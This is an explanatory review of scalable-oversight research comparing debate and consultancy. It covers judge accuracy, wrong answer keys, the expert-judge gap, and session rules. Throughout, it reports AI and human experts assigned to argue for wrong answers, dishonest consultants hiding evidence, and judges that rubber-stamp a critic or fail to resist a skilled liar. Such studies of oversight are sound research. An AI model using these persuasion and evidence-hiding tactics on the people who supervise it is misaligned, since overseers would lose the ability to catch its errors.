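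Judges in a debate never see the story, so without help they would do badly on the easy half too. The time limit is still useful because it helps identify questions that an expert could settle with one quote. If someone can answer a question in 40 seconds by searching for a keyword, the answer probably depends on a single sentence. Harder questions depend on evidence from several parts of the story, which gives a dishonest expert more chance to quote selectively. Michael and colleagues also removed any question that the untimed readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, and kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. For the wrong option, they used the answer that readers most often considered the best distractor.

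Pang and colleagues also checked that the right answers didn't stand out. Always picking the option that shares the most words with the text gives 26.6% accuracy, against 25% for guessing.

### When label errors look like difficulty

A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because correct answers to it count as errors. Filtering for difficulty therefore selects mislabeled questions along with hard ones.

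Keeping only the questions that readers or a model get wrong raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, and the better the model, the more it raises that share. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, hurried readers might fail half of the 950 sound questions, which is 475, and be marked wrong on practically all of the 50 bad ones. Bad questions would then make up 50 of the 525 questions kept, or 9.5% instead of the original 5%. A strong language model might fail only 95 of the sound questions, in which case bad questions would make up 50 of 145, or about a third.

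QuALITY uses untimed readers to prevent this, and their majority answer differed from the writer's for about 4% of questions. Some of the problem remained. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to three new untimed readers, the majority answer matched the official one for 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of the mismatches are probably reading mistakes, but a rough estimate of the floor is 3% for the easy half and 11% for the hard half. The hard questions are still far better for testing a protocol, because the baseline error rises by much more than the floor. Requiring every untimed reader to agree, as Michael and colleagues did, probably lowers the floor further. It also removes questions that careful readers find difficult, so the test covers fewer of the cases in which an honest expert would struggle.

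Datasets with automatically generated keys have the same problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report dropping BigCodeBench, APPS (the source of the harder questions in the New York University pilots) and OMNI-Math because too many labels were wrong. They also dropped ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the original ARC-AGI puzzles because their models had saturated them "up to label accuracy", meaning that the models' remaining errors were about as common as errors in the labels. On such a dataset the removable error is close to zero, even if the models still appear to get 5% or 10% of the questions wrong.

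The transcripts can help find bad labels. While running debates on BigCodeBench, the same researchers noticed that the tests sometimes didn't match the task description, and they built a corrected version of the dataset. Reading the sessions in which a judge confidently disagreed with the answer key is sensible in any such experiment, provided the researchers apply the same corrections to every condition.

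### Difficulty doesn't last

A question that is hard for one generation of judge models may be easy for the next. When Elasky and colleagues tested models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles published in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% on its own and Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%. Anthropic released the two models three months apart, in November 2025 and February 2026. Elasky and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to judge Opus 4.6. If an experiment used Opus 4.6 as the judge, the judge could solve most of the puzzles without help.

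Elasky and colleagues measured how a better judge changes the result. They reused the finished transcripts from the programming problems, so the questions, solutions and arguments stayed the same, but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the experts.

| Macro-F1 | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Qwen3.5-122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |
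| Debate's advantage | 14.0 points | 3.3 points |

Judges did as well with debate as before, but debate's advantage shrank to about a quarter of its original size because the stronger judge was better at spotting wrong solutions without a critic. A researcher who ran only the second version, with 100 problems instead of 976, would probably have reported that debate made no difference.

Old results are therefore hard to compare with new ones, even on the same dataset. If the gain from debate falls from 14 points one year to 3 the next, debate could have stopped working, or the judge could simply have improved. Readers need the baseline error and an estimate of the error floor to distinguish the two. Researchers can preserve the gap by keeping an older judge model, but then they learn about a judge that nobody would choose for real supervision. One advantage of human judges is that they don't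 improve with every model release, although the expert models do.

### Answering what you know and trusting the model for the rest

Question difficulty also affects how judges behave. When a test mixes easy and hard questions, people can do well with help from an AI system without ever checking what it tells them. *Confirmation bias*, a 2026 AAAI paper, argues that this may have happened in one of the best-known positive results on scalable oversight.

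That result comes from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their experiment follows a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Sandwiching uses tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted freely with an unreliable AI assistant, which had no debate opponent, and then answered multiple-choice questions.

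Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The others came from QuALITY and had a five-minute limit, which isn't long enough to read the story each question is about. Each task had five participants, who all worked on 100 questions. Without help, one participant in each task scored far higher than the other four, with 84% against 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two because they also beat the model's best result, and people who know more than the model can't stand in for supervisors who know less. With the assistant's help, the remaining participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

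A participant can achieve these gains, which look like successful oversight, without catching a single model mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, for an unaided score of 40 + 15 = 55%. The model is right 65% of the time. If the participant answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the others, they score 40 + 0.6 × 65 = 79%. This is 14 points above the model's score and 24 points above the participant's unaided score.

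If k is the share of questions the participant knows and m is the model's accuracy, the gain over the model is k × (1 − m). The gain falls from 14 points to 2 with a better model that is right 95% of the time. It also falls to about 2 if the questions are harder and the participant knows only 5% of them. The method therefore helps little when the model is strong or the questions are hard, which are the situations scalable oversight is meant for.

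The evidence that participants did this comes from the original transcripts, which Bowman shared. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and the pattern appeared again in a replication with a stronger model.

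This is suggestive but not proof, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong however well they questioned the assistant. The explanation also doesn't work for QuALITY. Participants hadn't read the story, so they couldn't already know the answers, and *Confirmation bias* found no link there between the number of messages and accuracy. The reanalysis therefore weakens the MMLU result but not the QuALITY result.

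The paper's experiments used two-option questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate.

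The main experiment gave people much more time. Its 106 participants each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received guidelines from GPT-4 on what to look up.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Preliminary experiment** | |
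| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 75% |
| People chatting with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both sides | 73% |
| **Main experiment** | |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People doing their own research | 74% |
| People who also had guidelines | 73% |

No group did better than someone would have by accepting every answer from the model, and in the preliminary experiment, people who only chatted with the model did significantly worse. In the main experiment, the guidelines made no significant difference to accuracy.

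This null result is informative, unlike one on easy questions, because people who did their own research were wrong 26% of the time, which left a lot of error to remove. The study was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48. If nearly all the errors were avoidable, it would probably have detected a method that removed a third of them.

The participants tried to check the answers, but their research mostly made them more confident in the model, even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The guidelines were also poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

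The paper didn't test debate with several rounds and a real opponent, so none of this counts against it, but it does show how much a result can depend on the mixture of questions. *Confirmation bias* recommends testing whether protocols keep working as problems get harder. One way to do this is to record each judge's answer and confidence before the session, then report the gain separately for questions the judge was already sure of and questions where the judge was guessing. If a judge accepts everything the model says on the second group, the judge's error rate on those questions will be the same as the model's.

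## Giving the experts an advantage over the judge

No current model outperforms people at everything, so researchers have to build the experts' advantage into the experiment. Each way of doing this reproduces only part of the problem. Most QuALITY questions, for example, are hard for a debate judge only because the judge can't read the story. This difference in access is convenient for an experiment, but future AI systems may reason better than their supervisors as well as having read more.

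### Four kinds of advantage

The simplest method is to hide a text from the judge. The experts read a story or an article, while the judge sees only the question, the arguments and any passages the experts quote. This imitates oversight of a system that has read far more than its supervisor has time to read. It also sets a natural target for the judge, which is to do as well as someone who has read the story. *Empirical Progress on Debate* expresses the hope that following a debate can make this possible. But the method doesn't capture differences in skill, since the experts lose their advantage as soon as the judge gets the story. In many of these experiments, the judge also gets help that a real supervisor would lack, because software checks every quote against the text and marks it as genuine or not.

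Using a weaker model as the judge gives the experts a broader advantage, which can include knowledge, reasoning and persuasiveness. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues chose a smaller model as judge to imitate a developer using last year's model to supervise this year's. But the gap between judge and expert may be small, or absent on the questions being tested. Carro and colleagues used general benchmark rankings to pick judges that scored below the expert, Claude Opus 4.5, but the five commercial judge models answered 85% to 93% of the experiment's questions correctly before reading a debate. Models from the same family may also make the same mistakes, so a judge could miss the same errors that the stronger model misses.

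Researchers can also withhold tools from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to some of their experts but not to the judge, which is a small-scale version of supervising an agent that can run code or search databases. However, a calculator helps only with arithmetic, and a judge without one can still follow the method.

Withholding reasoning time from the judge is similar. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues let the experts reason in private before each argument, while the judges had to answer at once. When the judges were also allowed to reason first, their accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so lack of thinking time wasn't what held them back. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges trusted their own reasoning over the experts' better arguments. In a 2026 training experiment, Wells and colleagues instead limited the expert's reasoning to 768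 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues think this was necessary because the model had almost nothing left to learn from the dataset. The limit gives the model room to improve, but it also weakens the expert and so narrows the gap between expert and judge.

Recruiting judges from outside the field comes closest to the real situation, in which people supervise a model with much wider knowledge. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment weren't specialists in the technologies under debate, such as bioprinting and nuclear fusion. One question was whether the Frontier computer became the first public exascale machine in 2022 or only the first public petascale one. A specialist would know the answer, and anyone else could look it up without a long chain of reasoning, so the question resembles a hidden-text question in which the hidden text is general knowledge. The researchers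 also wrote the statements without having specialists check them.

### The broadest comparison

Before 2024, nearly all the evidence on debate between language models came from reading comprehension questions about a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results held when the experts had other kinds of advantage over the judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave each question two possible answers.

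| Family | Task | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Long stories |
| | BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages |
| | GPQA-extractive | Graduate-level science; the experts see a specialist's explanation of the right answer |
| Nothing hidden | MMLU | School and university subjects |
| | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems |
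| | GPQA | The same science questions without the explanation |
| | GSM8KQA | School maths, with solutions written as code |
| Images | MMMU | University questions with pictures that everyone can see |

Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the experts in the main comparison. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, and only the last could handle images. A debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at the same time and the researchers kept the most persuasive of four drafts. Assigned consultancy also had three rounds and was run twice for each question, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once. In direct answering, the judge saw only the question and the two options. The hidden-text tasks had a further condition, in which the judge read the text before answering.

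Judges were more accurate after debates than after assigned consultancies in all three task families. The result is least certain for images, where there was only one task. The main text describes consultancy as significantly worse there, but the appendix does not list images among the significant differences between the two formats. With 128 questions, an accuracy of around 65% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

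The comparison with direct answering depended on the family and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, Gemini Pro 1.5 did about equally well with debate and without it (p = 0.11). When nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate. That result is weak evidence, since a standard correction for testing four judges would raise its p-value above 0.05.

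Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. When nothing was hidden from it, Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage against the debaters, which were copies of itself. The researchers think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Discounting Gemini Pro 1.5 seems right, but discounting Gemma is harder to justify, because scalable oversight will eventually have to work for supervisors far weaker than the system they supervise. Fine-tuning might also explain the results for all four judges. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions but hardly ever to judge debates, so the judges may have been better prepared to answer directly. If so, training them to judge could improve the results for debate.

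These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the strongest of them is now weaker than most judges in current experiments. Results with newer models are still mixed. When Carro and colleagues hid nothing from the judges and gave them no instructions about what to believe, debate significantly raised the accuracy of one commercial model, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

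Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between the judge's ability and the debaters' is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse after debates, and they suggest this may be because it was too close to the debaters in ability. But GPT-5.2 started from almost the same accuracy and improved, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, at least if it is measured by accuracy on the questions.

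### Letting the expert choose its side

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when experts defend the answer they believe instead of an assigned one. They checked which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave on its own, then reused only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended that answer. For open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side, and its opponent always had to disagree.

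The expert's choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. Judges did slightly better in consultancy than in debate when the expert's choice was right, but much better in debate when it was wrong. They gained more from debate on the wrong choices than they lost on the right ones, so they weren't simply more sceptical after debates.

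Even so, debate didn't produce fewer errors overall. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats and the weaker judges did worse in debate. The reason is that the expert was usually right. If q is the share of questions on which the expert chooses correctly, debate lowers the total error only when

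(1 − q) × (gain when the expert is wrong) > q × (loss when the expert is right)

When the expert's accuracy, q, is 88%, debate lowers total error only if it gains more than 7.3 points on the wrong answers for every point it loses on the right ones, compared with about 2.4 points when q is 71%. A more accurate expert therefore makes debate look worse on total error, even though the judge may be catching more of the expert's mistakes. Debate could still be the better choice for training, where accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones.

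The method has some weaknesses. The questions on which the expert chose wrongly were probably harder than average, which may explain why judges caught fewer of its errors than in assigned consultancy. The experts were also instructed to defend a given side, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would argue for an answer it had really chosen. And because the second debater is forced to disagree, it must attack right answers most of the time. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, and Elasky and colleagues' critics, who are allowed to agree with the proposed solution, come close to this.

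### Delivering evidence or improving judgement

Debate beat direct answering most clearly where a text was hidden from the judge, so it is unclear whether debate helps judges reason, for instance by exposing a flaw they would have overlooked, or only gives them the hidden evidence. If it only gives them the evidence, a list of quotes might work just as well.

Comparing debate with letting the judge read the text helps show whether debate works by passing on quotes or by adding better reasoning. Suppose a judge scores 55% without the text and 80% with it. If the same judge scored 85% after a debate, the arguments must have added something the text alone didn't give. A score of 75% could come from the quotes alone. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every judge did best with the full text, so the quotes alone could explain the results. Better reasoning could also have contributed,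 because a short debate contains only a fraction of a long story, and good arguments could make up for some of what is missing.

A more direct test is to remove the arguments and keep the quotes. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on QuALITY by Khan and colleagues, in which judges seem to have done better with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. That is strong evidence for the delivery reading, at least on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues also found that more skilled debaters raised the judge's accuracy on hidden-text tasks but made little difference where nothing was hidden. This fits the delivery reading too, since judges who can read everything themselves depend less on what the debaters show them.

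Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy can't tell us whether the arguments help the judge. In half of the consultancies, the only participant who has read the story has a reason to hide the decisive passage, whereas in a debate one participant always has a reason to quote it. Debate would therefore lead to fewer judge errors even if only the quotes helped.

Carro and colleagues reach a similar view from an experiment without a hidden text. They think debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Their model judges had probably met most of the relevant facts in training, so debate gave them little new information. The human judges knew less and gained more from debate. This explanation is plausible, but people and models differ in many other ways.

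There is also some evidence that debaters find the flaw and the judge fails to use it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, half of them on PrOntoQA, where the problem states every fact and the judge only has to apply the rules. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the opponent's mistake correctly. The 12 failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes:

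- In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater took advantage of it.
- In two, the honest debater argued badly.
- In two, the judge wasn't paying attention to the whole question.
- One was a logical error, and one was impossible to settle without an outside source.

The sample shows that a correct refutation isn't enough when the judge can't follow it. Since the researchers chose only failures, we can't tell from it how often debate prevented such errors.

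### Mathematics with nothing hidden

Mathematics problems are a good further test because the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. The expert has no hidden text to quote, so any benefit must come from its skill in solving the problem or checking the work.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of hard mathematics problems to their experiments on code and puzzles. These experiments were inference-only, meaning the researchers prompted existing models without training them on the verdicts. As before, the expert's solution stayed the same across formats. The first three columns of figures give macro-F1, and the last gives the fall in the judge's error rate from consultancy to debate, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

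| Expert and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the two stronger pairs, which contradicts the idea that debate's advantage depends entirely on hidden evidence. The gain for the first pair looks much larger in macro-F1 than in error rate, probably because the judge accepted almost every solution in consultancy and most of the solutions were right.

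The result is less impressive when compared with the column for the answer alone. Debate improved on showing the judge just the solution only for the first pair. It made no real difference for gpt-oss, and the smallest judge did worse with it. All three judges did worse after consultancy than with the answer alone. When the researchers read transcripts from their less capable models, they found that the expert's defence of its solution often persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. On these problems, much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from undoing that harm.

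Even a real gain may come from the judge copying a critic who is usually right, rather than from better reasoning. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the judge's behaviour is probably "rubber stamping". The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because the questions that a good critic gets wrong tend to be harder for the judge too. Still, a judge who mostly copies the critic is only as reliable as the critic, and would make more mistakes if the critic learned to mislead.

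### Confirming the gap before the main run

Researchers should test the model and the judge separately on the experiment's questions before running any debates, because a model's size or reputation doesn't guarantee that it knows more about those questions than the judge does.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* formalizes this condition. It defines each participant's baseline accuracy as the share of questions that participant answers correctly alone, and assumes that this accuracy rises with capability. The weak version requires the judge to be less capable than the better of the two experts, and the strong version requires the judge to be less capable than both. Debate experiments should normally aim for the strong version, since otherwise one of the debaters may know less than the judge.

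Overall accuracy isn't enough to measure the expert's advantage, because two experiments with the same accuracy gap can give the expert very different opportunities to correct the judge. In each of two hypothetical sets of 100 questions, for example, the expert gets 75 right and the judge gets 65.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 45 |
| Only the expert right | 15 | 30 |
| Only the judge right | 5 | 20 |
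| Both wrong | 20 | 5 |

In Set A, the expert could correct the judge on 15 questions and mislead it on 5. In Set B, those numbers rise to 30 and 20. The expert's advantage is less certain in Set B, where McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.20, compared with about 0.04 in Set A.

A hidden-text experiment should test the judge both without the text and with it, using a fresh copy of the model or a different group of people for each test. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the gap between judge and expert comes from information. Any remaining difference between the judge with the text and the expert comes from skill. If almost all of the gap comes from information, the experiment can't show how well debate works when the expert reasons better than the judge.

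The gap in solving ability between expert and judge can be misleading when the judge's task is to check finished solutions. On the programming problems used by Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate was 13.2 percentage points higher than that of its judge, Qwen3-4B, but debate didn't help that judge. Debate did help Qwen3.5-35B judge Qwen3.5-122B, although the gap in solving was only 8.5 points. Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better at checking than the judge. When debaters are assigned sides, accuracy also doesn't measure how well they can argue for a statement they know is false, which is partly why Carro and colleagues chose not to report their debaters' accuracy. That is a good reason to test how well the experts lie, but their accuracy is still worth checking, because an honest debater who doesn't know the answer can't expose a lie.

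If an experiment includes training, researchers have to repeat the measurement during training. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems on its own. The model it supervised started slightly below that and overtook it after a little training, so in the first steps the judge was not yet weaker than the model.

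## Setting the turns, lengths and evidence in a session

When the experts have an advantage because they have read a story the judge hasn't, each passage they quote reduces that advantage. Without limits, they could quote the whole story, and the experiment would test only how well the judge reads. Researchers therefore limit the number of turns, the length of each turn and how much of it can be quotation. They also decide whether the experts speak at the same time or one after the other, whether the judge can ask questions, and who ends the session.

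In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could quote 250 characters per round, so the pair could reveal at most 1.8% of the story per round and would need about 55 rounds to reveal all of it. The judge's score was log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue. Continuing 55 times would subtract 2.75 points, so a judge would score higher by answering 50/50 at the start, which loses only 1 point. Even 20 rounds would subtract a full point, and by then the debaters could have quoted at most 36% of the story.

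In practice, judges stopped much sooner. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds, with 362 characters of new quotes per round. That comes to about 977 characters, or 3.5% of the story.

Length limits can also be too strict. In pilots, debaters sometimes struggled to make a coherent case within shorter limits, though they didn't always use all the space that longer ones allowed. The researchers recommend that future experiments use questions on which the complete argument for the right answer is too long to fit in a debate, so that the judge has to rely on what the debaters choose to show and challenge.

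### The rules at New York University

The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. Each person could judge only one question per story, because after one session they would know too much about it. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and the two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
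2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge read the statements, wrote up to 750 characters of questions or comments, and updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge then either stopped or continued.
4. If the debate continued, one debater replied, then the other, and the judge took another turn.

Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The software highlighted genuine quotes so that the judge knew they were word for word. A consultant could write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 characters of quotes, so that judges could see as much text and evidence per round in consultancy as in debate.

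Most of these rules came from problems in the pilots. Opening statements are simultaneous so that neither debater can frame the whole dispute by going first, and so that a dishonest debater has to invent an account before seeing the honest one. Later speeches are sequential to make the argument easier to follow. The researchers also tried debates without any input from the judge, which ended when both debaters agreed to stop. In these, debaters couldn't tell whether they had dealt with a point and kept returning to old ones, and nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. Many debates also ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

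Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. With a length penalty, a debater who expected to lose could have scored higher by arguing badly to end the debate sooner.

The judge's penalty of 0.05 per round is small enough that even a slight gain in certainty can justify another round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of −0.47 before penalties. At 92% it is −0.40, a gain larger than the penalty. A judge at 50/50 would need to reach about 63% confidence in either answer to offset the penalty. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, which only affected their place on a leaderboard. Many still stopped earlier than the researchers thought they should, perhaps because another round also took time and effort.

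Under the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debater caught lying automatically loses. The New York rules were more lenient, since judges only had to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Human debaters assigned to argue honestly for that answer sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed like good strategy. Even so, judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

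### One question in both formats

Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on the same question. They chose the example because it shows well how the formats differ, so it isn't evidence of how often they differ this way. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

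The honest debater opened by quoting a passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested after a cache of arms was found, claim that a Russian framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge overlooked the arms in the honest debater's quote and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability.

In the second round, the honest debater pointed out the oversight and argued that the other side had shown only that Pashkov sold the arms, not why. The judge then gave the right answer a 60% probability. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a sentence in which Pashkov, who had taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which someone reports finding it there, after which the judge's final probability for the right answer was 99%.

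The judge would have scored log₂(0.30) = −1.74 by stopping after the first round. Two more rounds raised the score to log₂(0.99) = −0.01 and added only 0.10 to the penalty.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same remark about a disturbance, and the judge didn't reach the right one. Only the consultant had read the story, and a consultant defending the wrong answer had no reason to mention the planted invoice.

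### Results in the four conditions

Michael and colleagues used both human experts and GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, and all the judges were human. Each share of the story in the table is the average number of rounds multiplied by the average amount quoted per round.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
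| Judge error rate | 16% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotes per round (limit 500 characters) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Share of story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges made fewer errors in debate than in consultancy, even though they saw less of the story. This strengthens the result, because a lack of evidence can't explain the higher error rate in consultancy. The researchers suggest that a consultant needs more quotes because judges can't trust anything else the consultant says. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent fails to refute it.

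Length also explains only a small part of the 0.35-point difference in judge scores. Consultancies lasted 1.3 rounds longer on average, which accounts for about 0.065 points. The rest comes from more accurate verdicts and better-placed confidence.

The researchers also describe debates as more efficient, at 68% of the length of consultancies when measured in rounds. However, the two debaters together wrote more per round than a consultant did (1,319 characters compared with 1,004), so the average debate was about 89% as long in characters. Debate therefore reduced the experts' writing only slightly, although judges took fewer turns.

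The main result only just reaches statistical significance. The percentages in the researchers' analysis of errors fit 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, which makes the accuracies 84.4% and 74.0%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.844 × 0.156/154 + 0.740 × 0.260/96) = 0.053

The difference is therefore 10.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 21. The published p-value of 0.04 is slightly more favourable because the usual test for two proportions pools the two groups when it estimates the standard error. If one more debate had ended in a wrong verdict, the p-value would have been about 0.06.

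With GPT-4 as the expert, debate did two points worse than consultancy, but the interval runs from about 15 points worse to 11 points better, so this doesn't show that the formats were equally good. The limits don't seem to be what held the AI experts back, since GPT-4 used only about a quarter of its quote allowance in debates and a third in consultancies. Repeated material made up 35% of what it quoted in debates and 26% in consultancies, compared with 3% and 2% for humans. Judges rated its engagement with the other side's arguments at 1.6 out of 5 in debates, against 2.5 for human debaters, and a debater who seldom engages with those arguments can't do much to expose a lie.

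Dishonest human consultants persuaded judges to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time, whereas a judge who ignored the consultant and tossed a coin would have accepted it 50% of the time. About 48 of the consultancies had a dishonest expert, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 54%, which includes 50%. The judges may therefore have been no better than chance at resisting a skilled liar.

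### Why the judges went wrong

Four of the researchers read every human session with a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several. These were the most informative:

| Cause of error | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest expert left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
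| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Expert didn't respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |

In consultancies, the main problem for judges was getting evidence for the other answer from a consultant who wanted to hide it. If asked for evidence against their answer, a dishonest consultant could simply say there was none. Over the course of the project, judges learned to ask the consultant to extend a particular quote by a few lines, or to provide passages from parts of the story that hadn't come up. They also learned to suggest a version of events that fitted the other answer and see how the consultant tried to disprove it. Dishonest consultants, in turn, learned that it helped to look cooperative when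 a judge became suspicious.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) examined why human judges made errors when assessing language models' arguments about QuALITY stories. In consultancies, judges most often erred because they failed to get key quotes from a dishonest consultant. In debates, they usually erred because the honest debater made a weak case, often by choosing quotes badly.

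Michael and colleagues argue that the errors in debates should be easier to fix. Better debaters would miss less evidence, and judges could be required to wait at least one more round before deciding. Stopping after one round is particularly risky in a debate because the opening statements are simultaneous, so neither side has answered the other yet. In eight of the 24 debates that were judged wrongly, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing their mind. If waiting had corrected all eight, the error rate would have fallen from 15.6% to 10.4%.

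That is a best case, and the table doesn't prove that stopping early caused the errors, because it covers only wrong verdicts. If judges had also stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got right, early stopping wouldn't be associated with mistakes. The labels also depend on the judgement of people who knew the answers and had taken part as debaters and judges. Still, the researchers' suggestion would be easy to test by randomly assigning judges a minimum of either one or two rounds.

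Better debaters might not solve the problem of missed evidence either, because the dishonest side would improve too. The researchers acknowledge that judges' high accuracy may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters. Judges did make fewer errors when the debaters were human experts than when they were GPT-4, as proponents of debate would hope, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

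### Two earlier experiments that found no benefit

Members of the same research group had already tested debate on QuALITY questions twice, with shorter exchanges, and found no benefit.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. The writers didn't see the case for the other answer, so there were no rebuttals.

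The judges were 194 online workers. Some saw the story alone, some saw it with quotes from both sides, and some saw the arguments too. They had 90 seconds to look at the material before it disappeared, then 30 seconds to finalise their choice. Clicking on a quote took them to its place in the story.

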